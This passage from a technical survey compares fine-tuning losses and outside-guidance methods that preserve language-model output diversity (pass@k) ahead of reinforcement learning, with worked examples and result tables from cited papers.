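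No single value of $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ helped much. The best solved 39.5% of MiniF2F, and two of the four values tested gave no gain there. Pooling the attempts of five models, trained with values from 1 to 32, solved 43.6%, while the ordinary model solved 39.5% with the same total number of attempts. Combining models trained with different values therefore helped more than choosing the best single value.

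### TailSFT: dropping the examples that have improved most

TailSFT, the method of Malladi and colleagues, keeps the ordinary cross-entropy loss but changes which examples contribute to it. Before training, the program records the starting model's average loss per token on every example. At each step, it measures how far the loss on each example in the batch has fallen from that starting value. It drops a set fraction of the batch, choosing the examples whose loss has fallen furthest, and updates the model on the rest. The fraction can be constant or grow during training. A dropped example may count again later because the program makes a new choice for every batch.

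In this invented batch, the program drops one example in four.

| Example | Starting loss | Current loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.8 | −0.2 |

TailSFT drops example 2, whereas a rule that dropped the example with the lowest current loss would drop example 1, from which the model has hardly learned anything yet.

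The argument for measuring change is that the starting model already contains useful preferences among good responses. Suppose it gives two good responses probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02, and the ideal model would keep only these two, at 0.8 and 0.2. Training each response until its probability has grown by the same factor preserves the four-to-one preference, which training both to the same fixed probability would erase. In a simplified setting without prompts, Malladi and colleagues prove that using a shared growth factor, if it is chosen optimally, covers the ideal model at least as well as ordinary training or any fixed probability threshold.

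The theorem is weaker than it seems, because the best factor may leave the model unchanged. In the example, the starting model underweights both good responses by a factor of 10, so it already covers them perfectly at any sampling scale above 10. The relative rule had no advantage in an experiment on finding paths through a network, where every example started with about the same loss. All the filtering rules tested there beat ordinary training on pass@8, but TailSFT was slightly behind the others.

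The main tests trained OLMo-3 7B, an open base model, on one mathematics data set and three programming ones. Across these data sets and the benchmarks, there were 18 comparisons, and TailSFT had the higher pass@16 in 15. One exception was OMEGA-500, a mathematics test, where pass@16 was essentially unchanged (0.2 points lower). The other two came after training on OpenCodeInstruct, where pass@16 was 2.7 points lower on HumanEval+ and 1.1 points lower on LiveCodeBench. Results for pass@1 were mixed.

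The results for BigCode, another of the programming data sets, also show how much ordinary fine-tuning had cost. The table gives pass@16.

| Programming test | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | TailSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 75.9% | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| HumanEval+ | 79.3% | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| CruxEval, predicting inputs | 70.5% | 61.7% | 65.8% |
| CruxEval, predicting outputs | 32.1% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
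| LiveCodeBench | 32.3% | 30.4% | 33.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered pass@16 on all five tests, even though it raised pass@1 on MBPP+ from 36.8% to 53.0%. TailSFT raised pass@16 on four of the five.

Part of TailSFT's advantage on this data comes from its lower learning rate. The ordinary runs on BigCode and on Magicoder, the third programming data set, used a rate of 0.00003, while TailSFT used 0.00002. When both used 0.00002, filtering raised pass@16 on MBPP+ by 2.1 points instead of 4.1 after training on BigCode, though the gain after Magicoder stayed at about 3.5. At 0.00001, ordinary fine-tuning reached 79.5% after BigCode and 80.7% after Magicoder, higher than the TailSFT runs in the main comparison, but its pass@1 was lower by 3.9 and 1.5 points. A lower learning rate is therefore worth trying before adding a filter.

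### What the extra coverage is worth after reinforcement learning

Malladi and colleagues then trained matched pairs of models with GRPO, using four rollouts per prompt and the same settings within each pair. The table gives pass@1.

| Fine-tuning data and test | Before: ordinary | Before: TailSFT | After: ordinary | After: TailSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, hardest MATH problems | 24.8% | 25.2% | 57.7% | 60.3% |
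| Mathematics, AIME | 3.7% | 4.0% | 14.4% | 15.6% |
| BigCode, MBPP+ | 53.0% | 51.4% | 69.6% | 73.5% |
| Magicoder, MBPP+ | 55.4% | 54.6% | 70.5% | 73.2% |
| OpenCodeInstruct, MBPP+ | 58.3% | 55.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |

TailSFT gained 1.2 to 3.9 points in each of the five comparisons, including the three programming ones, where it had started behind. The largest gains came from BigCode and Magicoder, where the learning rates in the supervised stage differed. In the three comparisons with equal rates, the gains were 1.2 to 2.6 points. None of the reinforcement runs started from the ordinary models trained at the lowest rate, so it is unclear whether those would have done as well.

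An advantage of about two points remained on the hardest MATH problems when the group size doubled from four to eight rollouts. At this scale, the extra rollouts didn't make up for poor coverage.

### The coverage ratio

To predict where TailSFT will help, Malladi and colleagues compare the starting model with one ordinary fine-tuned model on problems where the starting model's pass@16 is between 5% and 95%. For each problem, they convert each model's pass@1 into an estimated pass@16 with $f(p) = 1-(1-p)^{16}$. They then divide the sum of the falls in this estimate after fine-tuning by the sum of the rises.

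Three invented problems show why this can warn of trouble when average accuracy improves.

| Problem | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | Estimated pass@16 before | Estimated pass@16 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 81% | 100% |
| 2 | 5% | 1% | 56% | 15% |
| 3 | 2% | 0% | 28% | 0% |

Average pass@1 rises from 5.7% to 13.7%. But estimated pass@16 falls by a total of 0.69 on two problems and rises by only 0.19 on the third, so the total loss is about 3.7 times the gain.

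A ratio above 1 means that ordinary fine-tuning lost more coverage than it gained on these problems. The ratio was above 1 in 11 of the 18 comparisons. TailSFT improved pass@16 on the selected problems in ten of those 11 and left it essentially unchanged in the other. It also improved several comparisons with a lower ratio, so a low ratio isn't a reason to rule the method out. This test somewhat overstates how well the ratio predicts improvement, because both are measured against the same ordinary run, and a bad run by chance would make both larger.

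### Protecting alternatives at each token

Other methods act on individual tokens. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the softmax update described earlier, which lowers the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities and raises the target's score by the total. Training on "I like coffee" therefore lowers the score of "tea" after "I like", although "tea" is just as sensible.

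Their method, GEM, pushes down the most probable alternatives more than cross-entropy does, and the improbable ones less. It replaces each probability $f_j$ in the update with $q_j$, which is proportional to $f_j^{1/\beta}$. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives cross-entropy. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the update pushes down only the most probable token, and it stops once that token is the target. The table uses their example of four tokens, with the third as the target.

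| Token | Probability | Cross-entropy | GEM, $\beta = 0.7$ | GEM, $\beta = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.31 | 0 |
| 3 (target) | 0.2 | +0.80 | +0.83 | +1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0 |

With $\beta = 0.7$, the value used in the experiments, GEM keeps raising the target's score but slows down sooner than cross-entropy. If the target has a probability of 0.9 and one alternative has the rest, cross-entropy raises the target's score by 0.10 and GEM raises it by 0.04.

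After fine-tuning on general instructions, the Llama-3.1-8B model trained with GEM had an entropy of 0.76, compared with 0.42 for the one trained with cross-entropy. With 100 samples per problem (pass@100), the GEM model solved 82.5% of the HumanEval programming problems and the cross-entropy model solved 75.5%. Their single-sample scores were almost the same, at 32.6% and 32.7%. GEM therefore avoided the loss of first-attempt accuracy that came with direct coverage optimisation, though on a different task. Weight decay, a standard way to limit overfitting, raised the cross-entropy model's pass@100 only to 76.6%. Li, Chen and colleagues left reinforcement learning from GEM models to later work.

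Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, did include a reinforcement stage. Their method, EKSFT, ranks the tokens in each batch in two ways, by the entropy of the model's next-token distribution and by how far that distribution has moved from the starting model's. It masks the highest-ranking tokens on either list, so the model doesn't learn to imitate them. Two further terms keep the distributions at the masked positions spread out and close to the starting model:

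$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{unmasked}} - \lambda_H\,\overline{H}_{\text{masked}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\,\overline{D}_{\text{masked}}$$

Here $\overline{H}$ is the average entropy and $\overline{D}$ the average KL divergence from the starting model.

Two Qwen3 models were fine-tuned on 3,000 worked mathematics solutions and then trained with reinforcement learning on 43,000 other problems. The results are averages over four competition sets.

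| Model and fine-tuning | pass@1 before | pass@32 before | pass@1 after | pass@32 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary | 41.0% | 63.3% | 45.8% | 70.2% |
| 4B, EKSFT | 41.7% | 68.4% | 47.4% | 75.8% |
| 8B, ordinary | 39.1% | 70.4% | 48.3% | 72.7% |
| 8B, EKSFT | 43.1% | 71.8% | 51.1% | 78.3% |

Masking alone doesn't seem to be enough. Without the two extra terms, average pass@32 before reinforcement learning was 62.5% for the smaller model and 67.0% for the larger, both below ordinary fine-tuning. Applying the extra terms to every token also did worse than EKSFT, so combining them with masking appears to matter. The competition sets are small, and on three of the four, a single problem changes pass@32 by 3.3 points.

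EKSFT and TailSFT both limit training where the model has already moved far from its starting point, but EKSFT also avoids tokens where the model is uncertain, whereas TailSFT keeps examples to which the model still assigns low probability. EKSFT used only 3,000 solutions, so an uncertain token may reflect one author's choice of wording, which there is little reason to copy. TailSFT's mathematics data had about 350,000 examples, where a low-probability response is more likely to contain something the model needs to learn. This may explain why both approaches worked, but neither group tested this explanation.

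Researchers disagree more sharply about examples that the model would be unlikely to write. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, give a token less weight if the text after it is less probable under the model than under the source that wrote it. They reason that the model will rarely produce that text during reinforcement learning, so training on the tokens that lead to it is wasted effort. Their method, PEAR, uses the importance weights described earlier, with clipping. On logic puzzles, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached a pass@1 of 38.3% after PEAR and reinforcement learning, compared with 13.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning.

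That is hard to reconcile with the idea that training should concentrate on the tail. However, favouring tokens to which the model already assigns high probability doesn't always help. In experiments by Liu, Sun and colleagues, models trained with DFT, which scales each token's loss by the token's probability, scored 6.7 and 8.4 points lower after reinforcement learning than models given ordinary fine-tuning. *PriFT* (2026) likewise reports that DFT gave a stronger model before reinforcement learning but a smaller gain from it, especially on pass@16. PEAR is based on whether the model could continue from a token, not on how probable the token itself is, and this difference may matter.

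### Choosing a loss and a stopping point

When to stop supervised training should depend on how many samples will be drawn per problem afterward. In the direct-answer experiment on MATH, the fourth epoch was best for one attempt, the second for 16 attempts and the first for 256. The fourth is a reasonable choice for a developer who will release the model without further training to users who see one answer. If reinforcement learning with groups of 16 comes next, the second is a better candidate.

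Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested this kind of choice on hundreds of models. They ranked fine-tuned models by several measures, trained them with GRPO, and compared each ranking with the models' final order by pass@1 on seven mathematics tests, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the two orders agree completely.

| Measure before reinforcement learning | Llama3-8B | Mistral-Nemo-12B |
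|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Loss on held-out examples | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

These figures are for models that differed in the number of examples and epochs. When the models differed in the choice of examples, pass@64 had correlations of 0.94 and 0.98, compared with about 0.70 for pass@1. Held-out loss doesn't work for that comparison, because each data set has its own held-out examples. Kang and colleagues suggest discarding any model that has both a worse score and a higher held-out loss than another, then ranking the rest by pass@64.

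The researchers don't recommend stopping supervised training as early as possible, because two epochs on half the examples usually beat one epoch on all of them for the same amount of computation, both before and after reinforcement learning. With Mistral, the score after fine-tuning kept rising for four epochs, but the score after reinforcement learning levelled off after two. The Qwen3 models reached similar final scores regardless of their supervised training, so the researchers left them out of the prediction tests.

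Pass@k can also stay high when supervised training has made later RL less effective. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen coding model for between 1 and 5.8 epochs. Pass@64 stayed between 89.7% and 93.2%, and pass@1 rose from 15.1% to 18.7%. But the best pass@10 during GRPO was 80.6% for the model fine-tuned for one epoch and 48.1% for the model fine-tuned for 5.8. The entropy of the first generated token fell from 0.227 to 0.120, which was a partial warning sign.

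The gap was much smaller in a separate evaluation with 128 samples per problem, where pass@10 after GRPO was 59.7% and 55.3%. All five Qwen models had lost pass@10 during GRPO, so the recipe suited them badly. A larger DeepSeek model, with a pass@1 of 35% to 41% before GRPO, showed no such decline with longer fine-tuning. Aphale and Liu note that most groups of eight samples have identical rewards once a problem's success rate falls below 8.3%. The DeepSeek models were far above that level, while the most heavily trained Qwen model fell below it during GRPO.

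Pass@k rankings are also less reliable when the models were trained with different losses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that neither large-k pass@k nor majority-vote accuracy, measured before reinforcement learning, always matched the models' order after it. For one Qwen3 model, the loss that gave the best score before reinforcement learning gave the worst score afterward.

Stopping supervised training too soon is also risky. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports reinforcement learning runs on a 30-billion-parameter model, started from checkpoints at epochs 1, 8 and 16. The runs from epochs 1 and 16 eventually collapsed, although the epoch 16 checkpoint had a higher pass@1 than the epoch 8 checkpoint. *SignalReasoner* (2026) also reports that an intermediate checkpoint led to clearly better results than the final one.

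Skipping supervised fine-tuning is worth testing if the starting model already produces correct outputs in a usable form. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised pass@1 on grade-school mathematics but lowered pass@32, while reinforcement learning applied directly to the same pretrained checkpoint raised both. However, in Liu, Sun and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3 models, fine-tuning first gave a higher pass@1, by 2.4 points for the smaller model and 1.7 for the larger.

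For a new task, a sensible starting point is to train with ordinary cross-entropy at two or three learning rates and save a checkpoint after each epoch. The developer can then compare the checkpoints and the untuned model by pass@k, measured as described earlier. If fine-tuning has lowered pass@k, or the coverage ratio is above 1, TailSFT is an easy change to try. Direct coverage optimisation suits tasks with short answers whose probability the program can compute exactly, if a lower pass@1 is acceptable.

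Short reinforcement learning runs from the two or three best checkpoints can reveal an early collapse, but you can't reliably use them to predict which checkpoint will end up best. Kang and colleagues note that the model that improves fastest at first may not finish highest. If pass@k is close to zero for every checkpoint and for the untuned model, the correct outputs have to come from a source other than these models.

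## Learning from outputs the model would not produce itself

If a model almost never samples a good output, the trainer has to get one from elsewhere. It might come from changing a few tokens in a reference answer, from a search that partly ignores the model's probabilities, from a person, or from a stronger model. The trainer then has to decide how strongly to train the model towards an output to which it assigns very low probability.

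### Targets in proportion to reward

Norouzi and colleagues let the reward itself define the training outputs. Their method, reward-augmented maximum likelihood, keeps the likelihood loss but draws its targets from

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(R(x,y)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(R(x,y')/\tau\big)}$$

instead of always using the reference. At each step the trainer draws an output from $q$ and raises its log-probability. The temperature $\tau$ controls how far the targets stray from the best output. As $\tau$ approaches 0, only the highest-reward output remains, and if that is the reference, the method becomes ordinary maximum likelihood.

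In the four-output example, $\tau = 0.1$ gives D about 97.5% of the target, B 1.8% and A 0.7%. In a softmax with one score per output, the expected update changes each score at the rate $q - p$, which is about 0.975 for D. Under the policy gradient, D's score rose at a rate of 0.00005, about 20,000 times slower.

Norouzi and colleagues show that if the reinforcement learning objective includes a bonus of $\tau$ times the entropy, the best model under either method matches $q$ exactly. Reinforcement learning measures the mismatch on the model's own samples, while reward-augmented training measures it on samples from $q$. Reward-augmented training therefore penalizes a model for leaving out any output that $q$ includes, just as maximum likelihood penalizes it for leaving out training examples.

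This method requires samples from $q$. Calculating D's share took all four rewards, but a real task has far too many outputs to score. Sampling is easy only when the reward measures closeness to a known reference, because the trainer can then construct good outputs without searching. Norouzi and colleagues used negative edit distance as the reward. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. Their program picks a number of edits, with probabilities that depend on the temperature, and then makes that many random changes to the reference.

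On TIMIT, a speech recognition test that counts errors in individual speech sounds, the error rate fell from 22.2% with ordinary training to 19.9% at a temperature of 0.9. At that temperature, almost every training target contained mistakes, often five to nine in a sequence of 20 sounds. The error rate rose to 20.4% at a temperature of 1.0. For English-to-French translation, with substitutions only, the best temperature raised average BLEU from 36.50 to 36.91.

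Neither experiment tested a black-box reward. The translation targets were chosen without BLEU, and a substitution counts as one edit whether it produces a synonym or nonsense. Norouzi and colleagues suggested sampling by BLEU with importance weights but left it to later work. Dai, Xie and Hovy (2018), in *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization*, call sampling from $q$ "quite challenging in practice" and note that researchers often resort to importance sampling.

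Importance sampling draws outputs from a distribution that is easier to sample from and weights each one by $\exp(R/\tau)$ divided by its probability under that distribution. If that distribution is the model, D appears in only about one in 625 groups of 16, as before. When D appears, its weight is more than a million times A's, so a single sample determines the whole update.

### Mixing the reward with the model's probabilities

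A less extreme target combines the reward with what the model already prefers. Ding and Soricut (2017), in *Cold-Start Reinforcement Learning with Softmax Policy Gradient*, maximise $\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[\exp R(x,y)]$. The gradient is the average of $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over outputs drawn from

$$q(y \mid x) \propto p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(R(x,y)\big)$$

Tan, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Connecting the Dots Between MLE and RL for Sequence Prediction*, show that this target and the previous one are two settings of a single formula:

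$$q(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\alpha \log p_\theta(y \mid x) + R(x,y)}{\alpha + \beta}\right)$$

Reward-augmented maximum likelihood lets $\alpha$ approach 0 and sets $\beta = \tau$, so the model's probabilities no longer affect the target. Softmax policy gradient sets $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. Ordinary maximum likelihood is also a special case, with a reward of minus infinity for every output except the example. The table compares the two targets on the four outputs, with the reward multiplied by ten in the last column to match a temperature of 0.1.

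| Output | Reward | Model's probability | Reward only | Reward and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 90% | 0.7% | 77.6% |
| B | 0.6 | 9% | 1.8% | 21.1% |
| C | 0.2 | 0.99% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| D | 1.0 | 0.01% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

D is 128 times as likely under the mixed target as under the model, and most of the other targets are outputs the model already produces. As the model learns, the target moves further towards D.

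Exact sampling is still infeasible, so Ding and Soricut build each target one token at a time. They compute how much each possible next token would increase the reward of the partial output, then sample a token in proportion to its probability under the model times the exponential of that increase. With ROUGE as the reward, this takes little compute, because every word not in the reference changes the score by the same amount.

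The model's log-probabilities and the reward increments are on different scales, and balancing them for each token would take a lot of tuning. Ding and Soricut instead switch at random between two extremes. With a set probability, the model alone determines the next token. Otherwise, the reward has a weight of 10,000 and effectively determines it. The loss includes only the tokens selected by the reward. For example, if the reference caption is "a man is sitting in the park" and the model adds "in" after "a man is", the reward then selects "the". This teaches the model to continue sensibly after it departs from the reference.

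Softmax policy gradient started training from random parameters, where a plain policy gradient failed to produce a useful model. On headline writing, it scored 37.8 on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest shared word sequence, compared with 36.4 for reward-augmented training and 35.2 for maximum likelihood. Some of its gain over reward-augmented training may come from decoding, since it also penalised repeated words at test time.

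That penalty was added because choosing tokens by immediate reward had produced headlines such as "US R&B singer Marie Marie Marie Marie". A second penalty stopped targets from ending too early. A more basic limitation is that the method has to score unfinished outputs. Half a program earns no reward from unit tests, so the sampler has to choose every token before the last one using only the model's own probabilities.

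### Reusing outputs that already have scores

A data set may already contain good outputs for a prompt, paired with other prompts. *Goal-directed Generation of Discrete Structures with Conditional Generative Models* (Mollaysa, Paige and Kalousis, 2020) trains models to generate an object with a requested property, such as a short Python expression that evaluates to a given number. The data pair each expression with its exact value, but an expression that evaluates to 11 is also a fairly good answer to a request for 10.

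Their starting point is that the expected reward is a sum of $p_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)$ over all outputs, so one can treat the rewards, rescaled to sum to one, as the sampling distribution and average the model's probabilities over it. They then replace the probability with its logarithm, for numerical stability, and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \bar R(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad \bar R(y \mid x) = \frac{R(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} R(x,y')}$$

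The method samples outputs from the training set rather than from all possible outputs, weighting each by its reward for the current prompt. For the expressions, the reward is $\exp(-\tfrac{1}{2}d^2)$, where $d$ is the difference between the requested and actual values. An expression that is off by one has a weight of 0.61, and one that is off by two has a weight of 0.14.

Taking the logarithm gives a lower bound on the logarithm of the original objective, but it changes the solution. In the four-output example, maximising the expected reward would put all the probability on D, whereas maximising the bound makes the model match $\bar R$, which gives D only 43% and leaves the expected reward at about 0.72. A reward that falls off steeply, like the exponential one, reduces this loss of expected reward.

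The average error of the generated expressions fell from 13.9 with ordinary likelihood training to 11.8, and the share within 3 of the requested number rose from 59.6% to 68.2%. The share that were exactly right stayed at 16.6%. On QM9, a set of small molecules, the generated molecules came closer to the requested values on all nine properties tested. On ChEMBL, which has larger molecules, they came closer on only five.

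This approach suits a black-box reward because the trainer only needs scores for outputs that already exist. However, it doesn't search for new outputs, so reweighting the data can't supply an output like D if the data set doesn't contain one. The share of valid QM9 molecules rose from 96.2% to 98.9%, but the share absent from the training data fell from 36.6% to 26.1%.

### Adding random choices to the search

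When there are no correct outputs to start from, a search can find some by occasionally departing from the choices the model ranks highest. Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017), in *From Language to Programs*, trained a model to turn written instructions into small programs. One instruction, for example, is to move a man with a yellow hat to the left of a woman dressed in blue. The training data include the scenes before and after each instruction but not the program, so the reward is 1 if the program produces the right final scene and 0 otherwise.

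For each place in the beam, randomised beam search picks a random continuation with probability $\varepsilon$. Otherwise it picks the most probable one remaining, as ordinary beam search always does. It never picks the same continuation twice, so a beam of 32 holds 32 different partial programs, whereas ordinary sampling from a peaked model keeps returning the same program.

Finding the correct program isn't enough, because many other programs reach the right scene for the wrong reason. For the yellow-hat instruction, a spurious program might move the person in the red shirt to position 1, which happens to give the same result. Guu and colleagues found at least 1,600 programs with the right result for the average training example, nearly all of them spurious. If a spurious program is 100 times as probable as the correct one, the policy gradient gives it about 99% of the weight, although both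 earn the same reward.

Their update spreads the credit more evenly among the correct-scoring programs $z$ that the search has found:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_z q_\beta(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x), \qquad q_\beta(z) = \frac{p_\theta(z \mid x)^\beta}{\sum_{z'} p_\theta(z' \mid x)^\beta}$$

The weights sum to one for each prompt, so a prompt whose successful programs are all improbable counts as much as an easy one. With $\beta = 1$, the spurious program in the example still gets 99% of the credit. It gets 76% with $\beta = 0.25$ and 50% with $\beta = 0$.

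The table gives accuracy on Scene, the domain with the most complex programs, for sequences of five instructions.

| Search | Credit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam, 32 programs | $\beta = 1$ | 20.1% |
| Ordinary beam, 128 programs | $\beta = 1$ | 13.9% |
| Randomised beam, 32 programs | $\beta = 1$ | 33.5% |
| Randomised beam, 32 programs | $\beta = 0$ | 42.4% |

Adding random choices helped more than making the beam four times as wide. In a separate comparison where each method used its best settings, the full method reached 46.2%, ordinary beam search 32.5%, and REINFORCE 33.9%. REINFORCE had made no progress until its sampling also included random choices.

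Equal credit is risky because it also raises the probability of unlikely spurious programs. In another domain, Tangrams, setting $\beta = 0$ lowered accuracy from 34.3% to 23.5%. The method relies partly on errors cancelling out across prompts. The right interpretation of "yellow hat" works in every instruction that mentions one, while spurious interpretations follow no consistent pattern and so tend to cancel out. Guu and colleagues suggest raising $\beta$ towards 1 during training, as the model's probabilities become more reliable.

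The search is also easier because the program language has few tokens. In a translation model with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a token chosen uniformly at random would nearly always be nonsense.

### Why a reference can upset the sample

If a good output already exists, the simplest approach is to add it to the model's own samples. Shen and colleagues did this in minimum risk training, with large gains in Chinese-to-English translation. But adding a high-reward output that the model would never have written changes the update for every other output in the set.

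Suppose a set contains A and B, with nearly equal weights. Their average reward is 0.55, so the update lowers A's score and raises B's. Adding D raises the average to 0.7. B is now also below average, so the update lowers the scores of both A and B, the outputs the model usually writes.

| Output | Reward minus average, without D | Reward minus average, with D | Probability before | Probability after |
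|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.05 | −0.2 | 90% | 73% |
| B | +0.05 | −0.1 | 9% | 20% |
| C | not in the set | not in the set | 0.99% | 5.9% |
| D | not in the set | +0.3 | 0.01% | 1.2% |

The last column shows the probabilities after repeated updates of this kind have raised D's score by 3 and lowered A's by 2 and B's by 1. D has become 120 times as probable, but C, the worst output, has gained more probability than D only because it wasn't in the set. The expected reward has risen only from 0.506 to 0.508. Further updates would eventually favour D, but a real model has an enormous number of outputs like C, and they might absorb much of the probability that the familiar outputs lose.

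The exact importance weight avoids this disruption, but it makes D's contribution almost zero, as the first section showed. It is also awkward to compute because it is a product over all tokens. Pang and He (2021), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, found that training with the full product was sensitive to its settings and slow to converge.

### Learning only from references

Pang and He's method, GOLD, drops the model's samples altogether and learns only from references. Each reference token contributes

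$$p_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})\;\hat Q_t\;\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

where $y^*_{<t}$ stands for the reference tokens before position $t$. The first factor is a simplified importance weight that uses the current token alone, and a floor of up to 0.2 keeps it from vanishing. The second, $\hat Q_t$, estimates the reward still to come. In the version that usually did best, it adds up the probabilities that the original likelihood-trained model gave to the next few reference tokens. GOLD therefore doesn't query an external reward at all. It assumes that a reference is good and that its more typical parts are better.

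On German-to-English translation, GOLD raised BLEU from 34.64 to 35.45. When an older recurrent model was trained to write questions about a passage, GOLD raised BLEU from 14.23 to 16.10. In a comparison using a stronger pretrained model, human judges preferred GOLD's questions 38.0% of the time and the likelihood-trained model's questions 28.5%.

However, GOLD produces a narrower model. The recurrent model's perplexity on reference questions rose from 29 to 158, because GOLD concentrates on tokens that are easy to predict and fits many of the others poorly. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) reports that GOLD had the highest repetition and lowest diversity of the methods it compared, and does badly when one input has many good outputs.

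That makes GOLD a doubtful preparation for exploration. Apart from the floor and the reward estimate, GOLD weights tokens as DFT does. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, DFT led to worse results after reinforcement learning than ordinary fine-tuning did. Pang and He's evidence against GOLD is weaker. On the question task, a policy gradient stage added 0.28 BLEU after GOLD and 0.32 after maximum likelihood, so GOLD kept its lead, but neither model gained much.

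### Solutions and hints from a stronger model

With language models, the outside output is often a worked solution from a stronger model. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) introduces LUFFY, which adds such solutions to the GRPO group. If the teacher's solution is the only correct one in a group of eight, dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of about +2.65 and gives each failed attempt −0.38. Once four of the model's own attempts are also correct, the teacher's advantage falls to +0.77, so the teacher's influence fades as the model improves, without a schedule.

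LUFFY sets the teacher's probability to 1 for each token the teacher produced, so the importance weight is again the model's own probability, and tokens the model gives low probability get little weight. LUFFY then reshapes these weights, a step that *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) describes as a way to avoid rigid imitation.

Other methods limit how often the teacher intervenes, or make its solutions more like the model's own. *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026) trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, and inserts an outside solution only when every attempt in a group has failed. The original expert recordings came from a system with separate planning and execution parts, and were very improbable under the model being trained. The researchers therefore had the model redo each task with the expert's plan in its prompt, then trained it on the new recordings with the plan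 removed from the prompt.

*Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) also has the model write the solutions, but gives it a hint on problems where its unaided attempts fail. An importance weight then adjusts the update to improve performance without the hint. The difficulty remains that, in its exact form, this weight is smallest for the solutions that needed the hint most.

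A teacher can also guide the model on its own attempts. *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026) trains the model on the next tokens the teacher would have preferred at each point in those attempts. It steadily reduces the weight of this training term to zero, because strong guidance helps early in training but may restrict exploration later.

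Outside help matters most when the model lacks a fact. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) notes that most guided methods assume the model has the underlying ability and needs help using it. A model that has never seen a fact may not state it in any of its samples, in which case the reinforcement stage gets no positive reward.

### Teaching near the limit of what the model can do

Teacher solutions take effort to produce and can make the model worse at what it already does well, so it makes sense to use them where sampling fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method on this idea. Each of the method's three rounds begins by drawing up to 256 samples per problem in each of three runs and recording how many it takes to get the first correct answer. The teacher then writes solutions to 20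 to 43 problems that the model either solves only after more than 32 samples or doesn't solve within 256.

The model first learns the teacher's solutions by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which maximizes their likelihood, and then trains with GRPO in a separate step. When many problems are unsolved, the researchers add easier ones for GRPO until enough groups have mixed results.

They compared this curriculum with the starting model and with plain reinforcement learning on MATH and two years of the AIME. The table averages their main results over these three tests.

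| Model | pass@1: start | Plain | Curriculum | pass@256: start | Plain | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.7% | 26.6% | 30.1% | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3% | 8.0% | 26.5% | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 19.8% | 13.7% | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.1% | 5.2% | 7.4% | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6.2% | 4.5% | 9.8% | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

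Averaged over the five models, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points. The result was 10.3 points higher than with plain reinforcement learning, which slightly lowered pass@256 from its starting value. With 256 samples per problem, the starting models had failed on 538 problems in total. The curriculum models solved 226 of those but failed on 38 that the starting models had solved.

The exception is Qwen3-8B, which had a higher pass@1 on MATH with plain reinforcement learning than with a teacher (46.2% against 34.4%). Plain reinforcement learning also did better on one of the two AIME tests, at both 1 and 256 samples. A teacher may add little when the model can already learn enough from its own samples.

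The pass@1 results warrant some caution because the paper's figures for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH after the curriculum are inconsistent. The main results give 63.9%, but the detailed values list 46.1% for one sample and 63.9% for two. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the detailed value is 60.4%, below the 66.4% for plain reinforcement learning.

The starting scores are also surprisingly low. Qwen2.5-7B solved 17.7% of the MATH problems with one sample here, compared with 39.0% in the tests by Talwar and colleagues, so some of the improvement may come from learning to finish an answer in the expected form. The AIME tests are small, which makes their scores noisy.

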